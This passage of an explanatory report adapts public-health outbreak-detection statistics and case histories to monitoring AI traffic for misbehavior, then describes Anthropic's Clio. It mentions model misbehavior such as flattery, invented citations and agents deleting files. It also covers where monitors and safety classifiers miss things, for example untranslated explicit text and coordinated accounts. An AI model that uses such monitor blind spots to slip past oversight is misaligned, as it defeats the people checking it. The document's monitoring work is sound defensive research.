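With the counts from the CUSUM example, betting on a doubled rate turns $1 into $2.34 after the first week and $30 after the fourth. But this assumes betting began in the same week as the fault. An ordinary week with 4 cases leaves the bettor with 29 cents of every dollar, so after a few quiet months almost nothing would be left to bet with.

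The Shiryaev–Roberts method avoids this by placing a new $1 bet every week and adding up all the winnings. After 100 ordinary weeks, the expected total is $100. If the company raises an alarm when the total reaches $100, the average run length is at least 100 weeks. In the example, the total rises from $56 in the fourth week to $269 in the fifth, which triggers the alarm. Allévius and Höhle describe a 2009 version by Assunção and Correa for cases on a map. Its users choose the maximum cluster radius, the size of the rise and the average run length they want.

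A company can cover 5,000 regions by averaging their totals and raising an alarm when the average reaches $100. A single region would then need about $500,000 to trigger the alarm on its own. By a rough calculation, a region with a doubled rate would reach this in about nine weeks, compared with 122 weeks for the rule that needs 16 cases in one week.

The guarantee holds only if the expected counts are right. If the company expects 4 cases in a region that normally produces 6, the winnings will tend to grow and eventually cause a false alarm.

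### What share of alarms are real

A false alarm rate that sounds low can still produce mostly false alarms if real clusters are rare. Call one kind of misbehavior monitored for one week a stream-week, and suppose that one stream-week in 200 contains a real new cluster. The method detects 80% of these clusters and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other weeks. The positive predictive value is:

(0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 0.29

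A company that monitors 20 streams for a year, or 1,040 stream-weeks, should expect about four real alarms and ten false ones, so only about 29% of alarms are real.

*Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* (Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues, 2014) separates this calculation into two parts. The prior odds are the odds of a cluster before anyone saw the data, here 1 to 199. The value of evidence is how many times more probable the data are with a cluster than without one, here 80% / 1% = 80. Multiplying the two gives odds of 80 to 199, or a 29% probability of a cluster.

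Andersson and colleagues use the number of cases instead of a yes-or-no alarm, and the result depends on the kind of outbreak they are looking for. Where 5 cases are usual, 10 can be evidence for a small outbreak but against a large one. In the running example, the 12 cases are about 75 times as probable if the region's rate has doubled as if it is normal. But they are strong evidence against a fault that multiplies the rate by ten, which would usually produce about 40 cases.

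The prior odds of an outbreak can matter more than the number of cases. In a test with simulated outbreaks of West Nile virus in French horses, Andersson and colleagues used prior odds of about 1 to 10 in autumn and 1 to 1,000 in winter, when the mosquitoes that spread the virus are less active. Four cases in an autumn week justified action, while five in a winter week did not, even though the five were stronger evidence of an outbreak. An AI company could use higher prior odds just after a model update, when a new fault is more likely.

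### Design choices for AI traffic

The New York tutorial recommends a baseline at least three times as long as the longest cluster the scan looks for. The health department usually looks for clusters of up to 30 days and uses a year of data. For COVID-19, it used only 63 days because access to testing was changing quickly. It also ended the data three days before each scan because most of the latest results were still missing. By that rule, a company looking for clusters of up to a week would need at least three weeks of data. It should also leave out any day whose conversations its AI judge hasn't finished reading.

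Past clusters left in the baseline make new ones harder to find. Suppose a region had 4 cases a week for eight weeks, then 12 a week for two weeks because of a fault. Those two weeks raise the average from 4 to 5.6, and the probability of 12 or more cases in a week by chance rises from 0.0009 to about 0.012. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend removing major past outbreaks from the data, but this works only for outbreaks somebody noticed. Allévius and Höhle describe the Farrington algorithm, a method common in Europe that automatically gives less weight to unusually high past counts. It could reduce the effect of unnoticed clusters in AI traffic, as long as they were short.

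Faults in the data can look like clusters or hide real ones. If cases drop everywhere else, one region can stand out, especially if it is large. New York therefore also scans for unusually low numbers of reports, to find laboratories that have stopped sending them. An AI company could use a similar scan to find products whose logs are incomplete or whose conversations no longer reach the judge.

With enough traffic, a trivial excess can pass a statistical threshold. In a region with 10,000 expected cases, 10,400 cases is four standard deviations above the expected number but only 4% more. The tutorial suggests setting a minimum ratio of observed to expected cases when such small excesses are of little interest. A company might require a ratio of at least 1.5 for flattery but set no minimum for an agent deleting files.

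The tutorial also divides alarms into four tiers. The last column shows how many chance results a company should expect from 20 daily scans if the p-values are accurate.

| Recurrence interval | Tier in the tutorial | Chance results a year, this tier or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days to under 1 year | Weak | 73 |
| 1 year to under 5 years | Moderate | 20 |
| 5 years to under 100 years | Strong | 4 |
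| 100 years or more | Very strong | 0.2 |

A company could have someone read the flagged conversations for a weak alarm and bring in an engineer for a strong one. With 999 simulations alone, a daily scan can't show a recurrence interval above 1,000 days, so the top two tiers require more simulations or the Gumbel curve. Levin-Rector and colleagues also advise considering the severity of the disease and the size of the excess. The company should mark whether each alarm is new or an earlier one with more cases, so it doesn't investigate the same cluster every day.

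After a judge update, running the new judge on old conversations keeps the baseline comparable. A model update is different because it changes the behavior the company wants to measure. If the company restarts the baseline on release day, any fault in the new model becomes part of the expected count and may never cause an alarm. For the first few weeks, comparing the new model with the old one on similar traffic is better.

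Meanwhile, the company can build a second baseline from the new model's own conversations, to detect faults that appear later. For systems with little history, Fricker and colleagues suggest starting the CUSUM with a 7-day baseline and lengthening the baseline as data accumulate. A CUSUM that compares the new model with its own past should restart at zero, so that it doesn't carry over the old model's excess.

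### Setting the threshold by cost and capacity

Before choosing a threshold, the company can replay old traffic that contains a known fault and see when the alarm would have gone off. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend testing on at least one past outbreak in this way. The company can repeat the test at many thresholds and plot the expected time to detection against the rate of false alarms, as described in *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve*.

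Where to stop on this curve depends on costs. Andersson and colleagues recommend acting when the odds of a real outbreak exceed a certain ratio:

threshold odds = cost of acting without an outbreak / net saving from acting during one

In the autumn example, unnecessary action costs €0.5 million, and action during an outbreak reduces the loss by €1.2 million, from €5.1 million to €3.9 million. The threshold for acting is therefore outbreak odds of 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.42, or a probability of 29%. For a large outbreak in spring, action saves €3.8 million, and the threshold falls to a probability of 12%.

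The table compares three alarm thresholds for an AI company with 20 streams and 5.2 real clusters a year. The sensitivities are assumed, and the company would have to replace them with results from its own replays.

| Weekly false-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Real clusters found per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 60% |
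| 1% | 80% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 29% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7 | 51.7 | 8% |

The company should look at what each step adds. Going from 0.2% to 1% adds about 8 false alarms for each additional cluster found, and going from 1% to 5% adds about 80. Suppose an investigation takes two person-days and missing a cluster is as bad as losing 30 person-days. The first step is worthwhile because it takes about 18 person-days to find each additional cluster, but the second is not because it takes about 160. If missing a cluster is as bad as losing 200 person-days, as it might be when an agent deletes customers' files, the second step is worthwhile too.

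But at 5%, the company would have about 56 alarms a year, which would take 113 days to investigate, compared with 29 days at 1%. A team without that much time can use the 5% rate only for the few most damaging kinds of misbehavior, and a stricter rate for the rest.

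## How often cluster alarms in public health were false

Health departments have investigated suspected disease clusters for decades, so their records give AI companies some idea of how many false alarms to expect. Some alarms come from residents who notice several cancers in their neighborhood, and others come from software that scans disease reports every day. Investigators have rarely found a cause for the cancers, but the daily scans have detected deadly outbreaks of infectious disease before health officials noticed them.

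### Cancer clusters reported by the public

Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed state and federal investigations from January 1990 to September 2011 that began because people thought their community had too much cancer. They searched for published reports and asked state health departments for more. They left out workplace clusters and investigations that began with a known source of pollution. This left 428 investigations of 567 cancer categories, such as leukemia or "all cancers".

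| Result | Cancer categories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 567 | 100% |
| Increase confirmed | 72 | 13% |
| Some evidence of a link to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| Clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

An increase usually counted as confirmed only if it was statistically significant for the same cancer and the same group of people that had caused the concern. If residents worried about all cancers and investigators found an excess only of lung cancer in women, that excess didn't count. This rule keeps investigators from picking whichever result looks worst. For Texas, however, the reviewers counted a cluster as confirmed if the health department recommended further investigation, even without a clear excess. Texas supplied 15 of the 72 confirmed increases.

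Some of the 72 increases probably arose by chance. If each of the 567 categories had a 5% chance of passing the test without a real cluster, about 28 would have passed. The number of chance increases could be higher, because residents had noticed the cases before anyone tested for an increase.

Agencies settle most inquiries about suspected clusters in a first conversation, for example by explaining that the cancers are common or unrelated. The 428 investigations cover only the inquiries that went further, so the share of all inquiries that lead to a confirmed increase is probably well below 13%.

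The review's coverage was uneven, with Illinois and Texas accounting for 258 of the 428 investigations, and New York State had done many investigations that it doesn't publish. But the missing reports probably include few successes. One health department that couldn't share its reports told the reviewers that it had conducted over 300 investigations without finding a cause. Earlier, the CDC found no well-established cause for any of the 108 clusters it investigated between 1961 and 1982. By 1990, Minnesota had looked into more than 500 clusters, and only one, in a workplace, had led to an important public health result about the cancer in question.

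### Charleston, Woburn and Toms River

The one cluster with a clear cause was around Charleston, South Carolina. Investigators found a large excess of cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, in one ZIP code. They then found four times the expected rate in the three surrounding counties, where the excess had lasted more than 20 years. Of the 19 patients in these counties, 12 had worked at the Charleston naval shipyard. Researchers already knew that shipyard workers exposed to asbestos often got this cancer, so the investigators explained the cluster but learned nothing new about the disease.

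The evidence is weaker from Woburn, Massachusetts, the subject of the book and film *A Civil Action*. Boys there had a clear excess of leukemia, but girls did not. Researchers compared children with leukemia to other children and estimated how much water from two contaminated wells had reached their homes. They examined exposure before conception, during pregnancy, from birth to diagnosis, and over all three periods combined.

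The estimated odds of leukemia were about eight times as high with exposure during pregnancy. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 95, so the data were also compatible with no effect. The trend across three levels of exposure was statistically significant only for this period. With four periods tested, the probability of at least one such trend by chance could be almost 20%.

In the Toms River section of Dover Township, New Jersey, girls under five had significantly more leukemia and more cancers of the brain and nervous system than expected, but boys did not. Residents suspected air and water pollution from nearby industrial sites, and investigators found that leukemia in girls was associated with some prenatal exposures to it. However, they had calculated many odds ratios, of which some were significantly raised, others were significantly lowered, and most were close to 1. By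 2012, nobody had confirmed the Woburn or Toms River findings elsewhere.

### Why so few investigations found a cause

At a national conference in 1989, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman gave five reasons why studying individual clusters does little to explain disease:

- Each cluster is too small for useful research.
- Reports often define the disease vaguely or combine several diseases.
- Investigators choose the population after seeing the cases.
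- They often have only a poor description of the suspected exposure, or none.
- Publicity can make it impossible to collect unbiased data.

Many of the later investigations had the same problems. About half of the 567 categories were "all cancers", and the reports on half of the 48 suspected brain cancer clusters named no possible cause. Goodman and colleagues doubt that more money would help, because states that could afford more thorough investigations were no more likely to reach definite conclusions.

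Other epidemiologists replied that investigations have purposes besides finding causes. Raymond Neutra argued that responding promptly to worried residents is part of good public health practice, and the CDC told agencies in its 1990 guidelines not to ignore reports. In their 2014 paper, Goodman and colleagues add that an investigation can uncover other local hazards that an agency can fix, and lets the agency explain cancer screening and prevention. An agency that refused to investigate might also miss the rare cluster whose cause it could find.

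These are good reasons to respond to people, but they don't make a cause easier to find. They also apply more to complaints about an AI model than to alarms from a scan, because a user who reports a fault expects an answer, whereas a company can set aside a weak alarm from its own software without upsetting anyone.

### An unconfirmed cluster may still be real

The other 495 cancer categories were not necessarily false alarms. In a small community, even a large increase in risk can go unconfirmed. Suppose a town would average 2 cases of a cancer over some period at the normal rate. It would need at least 6 for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rate had doubled, the town would have 6 or more cases only about 21% of the time.

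Cancer also takes a long time to develop, usually decades in adults. By then, many people who were exposed may have moved away, and some patients who live in the town may have been exposed somewhere else. Cancer registries usually record only a patient's current address. They can also take up to two years to complete their data, so an investigator who checks early may undercount recent cases.

Some investigations never tested for an excess. Missouri, for example, would stop investigating if the reported cancers were too different from one another or too spread out, which left open whether the cancer rate was normal. The 13% is therefore the share of suspected increases that investigators confirmed, and the share that were real could be higher or lower.

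### New York's daily scans

Automated disease surveillance is more like AI monitoring, because software checks the same data streams every day and raises the alarms. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the city's health department scanned reports of 35 diseases with the space-time permutation scan. For three intestinal infections, the department ran a second scan limited to children under five, which made 38 scans a day.

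On Friday, July 17, 2015, the software detected eight cases of Legionnaires' disease over eight days, centered in the South Bronx. Legionnaires' disease is a pneumonia that people catch by inhaling droplets of contaminated water. The whole city had 434 cases a year at the time, or an average of nine to ten every eight days. Staff noticed the increase independently on Monday, and a nurse at a local hospital called about it on Tuesday. The outbreak eventually caused 138 cases and 16 deaths (Orkis, Peterson and colleagues, 2018, *Simulation of Legionnaires’ disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA*). Investigators traced it to a hotel's cooling tower.

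The alarm had a recurrence interval of 500 days, so with 38 daily scans the department should expect about 28 results this strong by chance each year. The alarm alone was therefore modest evidence of an outbreak. It was useful because staff learned from it where to look while the outbreak was still small.

The same approach worked again in Central Harlem on July 25, 2025. McGibbon's *Outbreak of Legionnaires’ Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem* reports that a scan found eight positive tests among people living within a 1-km radius. The department confirmed five of them as cases within hours and began an investigation. It eventually confirmed 118 cases and recorded seven deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts*.

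The department also acted on an outbreak of shigellosis, a contagious intestinal infection, in an observant Jewish community in Brooklyn. The scan detected it in November 2014, when there were nine cases. Staff didn't routinely investigate individual cases of shigellosis, so without the scan they would have found the outbreak later. They visited schools and daycare centers to promote handwashing, and the outbreak subsided by mid-March.

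Other alarms led to no action. In one, six men in Manhattan were diagnosed with amebiasis, an intestinal infection, within 12 days of each other. They lived within a radius of about a third of a mile, but none handled food or worked in daycare, so the department did nothing further. In another, six members of a Bronx household had caught giardiasis, another intestinal infection, while traveling abroad. This alarm had a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, twice that of the deadly South Bronx outbreak.

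The household's infections had a common cause, so calling that alarm false would be misleading, even though nobody in the city needed to respond. An AI company could get similar alarms when its own testers try to provoke misbehavior. The rate of misbehavior really is higher in the testers' conversations, but the company already knows why.

### Fewer alarms than chance would predict

Greene and colleagues counted 28 separate alarms in a year at the department's usual threshold, a recurrence interval above 100 days. Staff considered this a reasonable number to investigate. But as the table shows, 38 daily scans should produce far more than 28 chance results in a year.

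| Recurrence interval needed for an alarm | Chance results expected per year | Separate alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | 462 | 70 |
| More than 100 days | 139 | 28 |
| More than 365 days | 38 | 18 |

Part of the difference arises because the department counted a run of alarm days as one alarm. If chance clusters lasted five days on average, 139 chance results would produce only about 28 alarms.

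Rare diseases also produce fewer chance alarms than the formula assumes. Nine of the 35 diseases had fewer than ten cases a year. The scan calculates a p-value by shuffling the dates among the cases. With four cases, there are at most 24 ways to do this, so the p-value normally can't fall much below 0.04, but an alarm requires a p-value below 0.01. Twelve diseases had no alarms even at the 30-day threshold.

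The 28 alarms could therefore have arisen largely by chance, and their small number does not show that they were real. The evidence for real clusters is stronger for Legionnaires' disease. At the 365-day threshold, its scan should have produced one chance result a year, but it raised about nine separate alarms. Some of these may have belonged to the same outbreak, or the scan's p-values may have been too low, but chance alone is a poor explanation. The other 37 scans together produced about nine alarms at this threshold, far fewer than the 37 chance results the formula predicts.

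Greene and colleagues do not say how many of the 28 alarms were for real outbreaks, so we can't calculate the system's positive predictive value.

### One link found among about 66 COVID-19 clusters

The department had less success explaining clusters of COVID-19. *Detecting COVID-19 Clusters at High Spatiotemporal Resolution, New York City* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a scan for places where an unusually high share of tests came back positive. The scan used tests as the population at risk because the number of people getting tested kept changing.

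In June 2020, the scan found six patients who lived within 0.6 km of the cluster's center. Interviews revealed that two of them had attended the same gathering, where people had not kept their distance. The department responded with testing and contact tracing. It tried to investigate about 65 other clusters through July and found no such link in any.

The cluster with the link had a recurrence interval of one day, meaning that chance alone would produce a cluster that strong about once a day. The department would not have looked at it under its usual threshold of 100 days. Greene and colleagues suggest that they may have found so few links because patients often didn't respond, investigation procedures changed, or the virus was spreading through many small gatherings. Some of the 65 clusters could therefore have been real increases without a single source.

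The department stopped interviewing patients in clusters to look for links and instead used the clusters to decide where to offer testing and education. One cluster of 20 cases, with a recurrence interval of 55 days, helped it choose an area. An AI company could also respond to a cluster before it knows the cause, for example by having people read more conversations from that region.

### Tests with artificial outbreaks

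Researchers can't tell from real alarms alone how many outbreaks a system has missed. To measure this, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, added artificial outbreaks to two years of emergency-room data from New York City. They classified visits by symptoms, such as diarrhea or breathing problems. They tested six methods on citywide totals in 300 data sets and four methods for finding local clusters in another 120, with one artificial outbreak in each data set.

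The table shows the share of outbreaks that each method detected at a specificity of 95%.

| Method | What it monitored | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters forecast | City total | 19% |
| ARIMA forecast | City total | 16% |
| Regression | City total | 15% |
| Modified EARS C2 | City total | 13% |
| Temporal scan | City total | 11% |
| CUSUM | City total | Under 2% |
| Spatial scan | ZIP codes | 3% |
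| Bayesian regression | ZIP codes | 2% |
| Space-time permutation scan | ZIP codes | 0% |
| Mixed-model regression | ZIP codes | 0% |

The best method, Holt-Winters, forecasts each day's count from past counts, giving more weight to recent ones. For all methods, fewer than 7% of alarms corresponded to an artificial outbreak.

The test was harsh. The local outbreaks added an average of only two cases a day to each affected ZIP code, where the usual count was four and the standard deviation was five. The two years of data also contained real outbreaks, and the test counted any alarm for one of these as false.

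The low positive predictive values were almost inevitable. With a single one-day outbreak in 730 days, a method with 95% specificity would raise false alarms on about 36 days. Even if it always found the outbreak, its positive predictive value would be about 3%.

The headline figure of 19% is also hard to reconcile with Mathes and colleagues' breakdown of the Holt-Winters results by the size and shape of the outbreak. Every figure in the breakdown is higher, from 27% for small outbreaks with a single source to 95% for large one-day spikes. These can't average to 19%, so either the headline figure was calculated differently or one set of figures is wrong. The breakdown does show that large, sudden increases were much easier to find.

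The CUSUM result contradicts the simulations by Fricker and colleagues, in which the CUSUM clearly beat C2. The difference may be due to Mathes and colleagues using real data, which was less regular than the simulated counts. A CUSUM adds up forecast errors, so if the forecasts are too low for several weeks during a flu season, the sum becomes high without an outbreak. Mathes and colleagues would then have needed a very high threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. An AI company should therefore test a CUSUM on its own traffic before relying on it.

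The permutation scan found none of the artificial outbreaks in the emergency-room data, but the same method detected the Legionnaires' outbreak in the South Bronx. The type of data probably matters more than the algorithm. New York City has about one case of Legionnaires' disease a day and almost 800 emergency-room visits a day for breathing problems, so eight extra cases are much easier to detect in the Legionnaires' data than in the emergency-room data. For the same reason, a company is more likely to find a small cluster of invented citations by scanning for invented citations than by scanning for unhappy users.

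Some outbreaks develop too slowly for a scan to detect, even in good data. Orkis and colleagues added three artificial outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease to a year of reports from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They copied the timing and spread from published outbreaks and used New York's 100-day threshold.

| Artificial outbreak | Time from third case to alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 cases in 38 days | 5 days |
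| 84 cases in 82 days | 33 or 38 days |
| 10 cases in 163 days | Never detected |

The scan detected the outbreak of 84 cases after 33 days when it looked for clusters lasting up to 180 days, and after 38 days when it looked only for clusters lasting up to 30 days. In the real version of the smallest outbreak, New Jersey health officials had noticed that patients lived in nearby apartment buildings for older people. New York now runs a separate check that lists any address with two or more cases within a year. A similar rule for AI traffic could list any customer with two cases of a rare and serious kind of misbehavior, such as an agent deleting files.

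### Respiratory infections in the Netherlands

van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010), in *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, tried to explain every alarm from a national system. They took 290,762 hospital admissions for lower-respiratory infections between 1999 and 2006 and ran the permutation scan on them week by week, as if they were monitoring at the time. At a threshold of one year, they got 221 alarms. They combined alarms that overlapped in place and time, which left 35 clusters, or about five a year.

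| Likely explanation | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Legionnaires' disease | 2 |
| Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) | 9 |
| Influenza | 8 |
| RSV and influenza | 4 |
| Data error | 1 |
| No explanation found | 11 |

The data error happened because a hospital had registered one patient under 28 identities. An AI company that counts users would have the same problem if one person opened 28 accounts.

Chance would have produced only about eight alarms in this period, so most of the 221 must have had some other explanation. But chance could account for many of the 11 unexplained clusters, if each one came from one or two alarms. Raising the threshold to five years reduced the unexplained clusters from 11 to 6 and still detected both outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease.

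These were the country's two largest outbreaks of that disease in a decade, and van den Wijngaard and colleagues had chosen them in advance as a test. One began at a flower show in 1999 and caused 188 cases, 21 of them fatal. A daily scan would have detected it two days before the national alert. The other, in Amsterdam in 2006, caused 30 cases, and a daily scan would have detected it three days after the alert.

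Most of the other clusters were ordinary winter infections. An official looking for a new or unusual disease would have had to check about 17 clusters for each of the two outbreaks. Many clusters in AI traffic will probably also have familiar explanations, such as a known weakness that becomes more visible when students have exams.

### Hospital outbreaks

Hospitals report much higher positive predictive values. *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* (Leclère, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 29 studies of methods ranging from simple rules to scan statistics. When experts judged the alarms, they generally considered more than 75% of them real, and 96.5% in one study. Sensitivity varied from 17% to 100%.

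Part of this variation comes from the lack of a standard definition of an outbreak. In two studies, experts agreed well on which alarms were real, but in a third, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from poor to moderate. Leclère and colleagues think some of the disagreement may have arisen because the third study asked about both the probability of an outbreak and the right response. A company that asks its staff to grade alarms should ask these two questions separately.

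Genetic testing can remove many false alarms. In a German hospital, one rule raised an alarm when two infections with a resistant bacterium occurred on the same ward within two weeks. Its sensitivity was 100%, but its specificity was only 47%. When researchers also required the bacteria to match genetically, specificity rose to 95% and sensitivity stayed at 100%. However, they used a scan statistic to decide which outbreaks were real, so these figures show how well the rule agreed with the scan.

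Hospitals often use simple rules to detect outbreaks. *Automated Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Hospitals* (Huang, Yokoe and colleagues, 2010) found that a rule of three new cases on a ward within two weeks often flagged events that were likely to happen by chance. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how common the infection usually is on that ward.

The best evidence on whether alarms help comes from a randomized trial. In *A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread* (2024), Baker, Septimus and colleagues ran a scan in 82 US hospitals from July 2019 to January 2022, but only half of the hospitals received its alarms. All of them followed the same procedure when they knew of an outbreak.

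The scan flagged 647 clusters, while the hospitals' usual methods found 23. The scan caught nine of those 23, seven of them before the usual methods did. Most of the 14 it missed were minor or involved data outside the scan, but three spread across units that the hospitals had not considered related, so the scan never tested those units together. A company that scans only within fixed topics could miss a cluster in the same way.

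Baker and colleagues counted every cluster above a 200-day threshold as an outbreak, so they didn't measure how many were false. At this threshold, a single daily scan would flag almost two clusters a year by chance, and the hospitals averaged 3.2 clusters a year across many kinds of bacteria and fungi. An unknown share of the 647 clusters may therefore have been due to chance.

The alarms did not significantly reduce the number of further cases. After accounting for earlier differences between the two groups, hospitals with alarms had 22% fewer additional cases per outbreak, but the confidence interval ran from 60% fewer to 52% more. The reduction was 64% before the pandemic overwhelmed the hospitals, but Baker and colleagues decided on that comparison only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence. The alarms may have helped only while staff had time to respond, and some hospitals reported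 being too busy during the pandemic to respond properly.

### How the definition of a true alarm sets the score

The false alarm rate of Yemen's early warning system depends heavily on whether a true alarm means a verified alert or a confirmed outbreak. Clinics report cases electronically, and the system sends a text message when a disease passes a set threshold. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* (Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013. Health workers verified 1,561 of them as true, a positive predictive value of 75%, but officials confirmed only six outbreaks.

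A true alert was supposed to have both laboratory confirmation and enough cases that met the case definition. But laboratories were scarce during the war, so Dureab and colleagues relied mainly on the case definitions. In practice, an alert often counted as true if the reported illness was present, which is much easier to establish than an outbreak.

Dividing six outbreaks by 2,075 alerts understates how often the alerts were correct, because one outbreak can cause hundreds of alerts in different clinics, all of which may be correct. In 2017, the system sent 126,555 alerts and detected five outbreaks, while its official positive predictive value rose to 95%.

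The next table applies an easier and a harder standard to the same alarms in three of the studies.

| Alarms | Easier standard | Share | Harder standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer categories | Confirmed increase | 13% | Clear cause | 0.2% |
| Dutch respiratory clusters | Likely infectious cause | 66% | Legionnaires' outbreak | 6% |
| Yemeni alerts, 2013 | Verified alert | 75% | Outbreaks per alert | 0.3% |

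An AI company's share of real alarms could similarly depend on how it defines a real alarm. If most of the flagged conversations only have to contain true misbehavior, nearly all alarms may count as real, because the model misbehaves at some rate everywhere. Fewer will count if the company requires a higher rate of misbehavior in a fresh sample, and fewer still if an engineer has to find a cause. The company should report the share of alarms that meets each of these three standards separately.

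The number of alerts also affected how quickly people could respond. In 2016, health workers in Yemen checked only 21% of the most urgent alerts within the required 24 hours. Dureab and colleagues describe alerts about severe diarrhea in one province that came weeks before the government declared a cholera outbreak in the capital. The alerts were probably correct, but nobody verified them in time, so they didn't give the country an earlier warning.

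*Early warning system using primary health care data* tested the EARS rules and another method on clinic visits for respiratory problems in Brazil. In checks with different thresholds and baselines, the methods detected 60% to 68% of outbreaks, but only 6% to 11% of their alarms were true positives. Many alarms came at seasonal peaks, which these methods adjust for poorly. Regions with small populations had the fewest true positives.

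*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (2026) combines results from several countries into an average positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were true) of 36%. This average is a poor forecast for an AI company because the individual values ranged from 6% to 95%, and the confidence interval for the average was 14% to 66%. The highest values came from Yemen's system, which used an unusually loose definition of a true alarm, so averaging them with stricter measures gives a figure that doesn't describe any of the systems.

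### Why outbreaks were easier to explain than cancer clusters

Infectious outbreaks often have a single source that investigators can identify. In Central Harlem, tests found *Legionella* bacteria in a dozen cooling towers. Healthbeat's *Health Department identifies two city buildings as sources of Legionnaires’ disease outbreak* (2025) reports that molecular analysis then showed which two buildings were responsible. *Detection of a Serratia sarumanii outbreak in neonatal intensive care units* describes a similar investigation at a hospital in the Philippines, where researchers used whole genome sequencing to follow up a 2022 alarm from a routine scan.

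Most cancers have no such marker of their source, and the exposure that caused them may have ended decades ago. Charleston was an exception because pleural cancer is rare and has a well-known cause, and investigators could find out where the patients had worked. AI misbehavior shares some features with both kinds of disease.

| Condition | Infectious outbreak | Cancer cluster | AI misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
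| Time from exposure to case | Usually days or weeks | Often decades | Usually within one conversation |
| Record of exposure | Recent memories and samples | Usually incomplete | Usually in the logs |
| Evidence that cases share a source | Often a genetic match | Rarely any | Similar inputs or software versions |
| Possible causes | Usually one germ | Many | One bug or many influences |
| Effect of removing the source | New cases soon stop | Visible only after years, if at all | Often visible within days |

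AI companies have an advantage over cancer investigators in the first two rows. Cancer investigators may have to ask people where they lived 20 years ago, while an AI company can see the request, the model version and the tools involved. But AI companies have no equivalent of a genetic match. Two invented citations look much the same whether they come from a broken search tool or from the model's general tendency to guess.

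Some faults in AI systems are therefore like a contaminated cooling tower. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful after a long pause began on a particular date and had a single source, which engineers could remove. Alarms for such faults should be relatively easy to confirm. Flattery that is slightly more common among lonely users is more like cancer. It may result from many training examples, the user's wording and the length of the conversation, and there may be no single change that would stop it. A company may confirm that flattery is more common among these users and still never find out why, as happened with most of the 72 confirmed cancer increases.

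Publicity can distort AI data too, and much faster than in a cancer investigation. When a screenshot of a strange answer spreads online, thousands of people may try to reproduce it. The scan will then find a large cluster of real cases, most of which would never have occurred without the screenshot.

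## Systems that look for unknown misbehavior in AI traffic

AI companies and academic researchers have built several tools for finding problems that nobody listed in advance. Like epidemiologists' open searches, these tools scan all the data for anything that stands out. But with most of them, a person has to judge whether chance could explain a finding.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

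1. A model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", which are attributes such as its topic or language. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio makes an embedding of one written facet, usually the topic, and groups similar conversations with a method called k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centers and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its conversations, and repeats this until the groups settle.
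3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad categories at the top.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can color by size, growth or the scores of a safety classifier (a model that detects harmful conversations).

Tamkin and colleagues call the k-means groups "clusters", but each group is only a candidate region and doesn't necessarily have a raised rate of anything. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the company in the running example could easily afford to do it every week.

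Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify broad topics. But a 5% success rate for guessing means there were only about 20 categories, so the test doesn't show that Clio can separate a few hundred unusual conversations from the rest.

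### What Clio found

Clio exposed several networks of coordinated accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a large group, and staff banned the accounts after investigating. Some other accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and others resold access to Claude. These were clusters of human misuse, which may be easier to find than model misbehavior because automated accounts tend to send very similar requests.

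Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² = 0.50).

The groups where the two measures disagreed were more informative. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so many personal details. They also wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and creatures, and harmless programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

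With few resources, this comparison can find regions where a judge's specificity or sensitivity is low. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct, although it also comes from an AI judge. If the judge and the classifiers make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Where Clio falls short

In general runs, Clio protects privacy by dropping any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that such layered protections can still fail. In safety runs, Anthropic applies neither the minimum sizes nor the removal step, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

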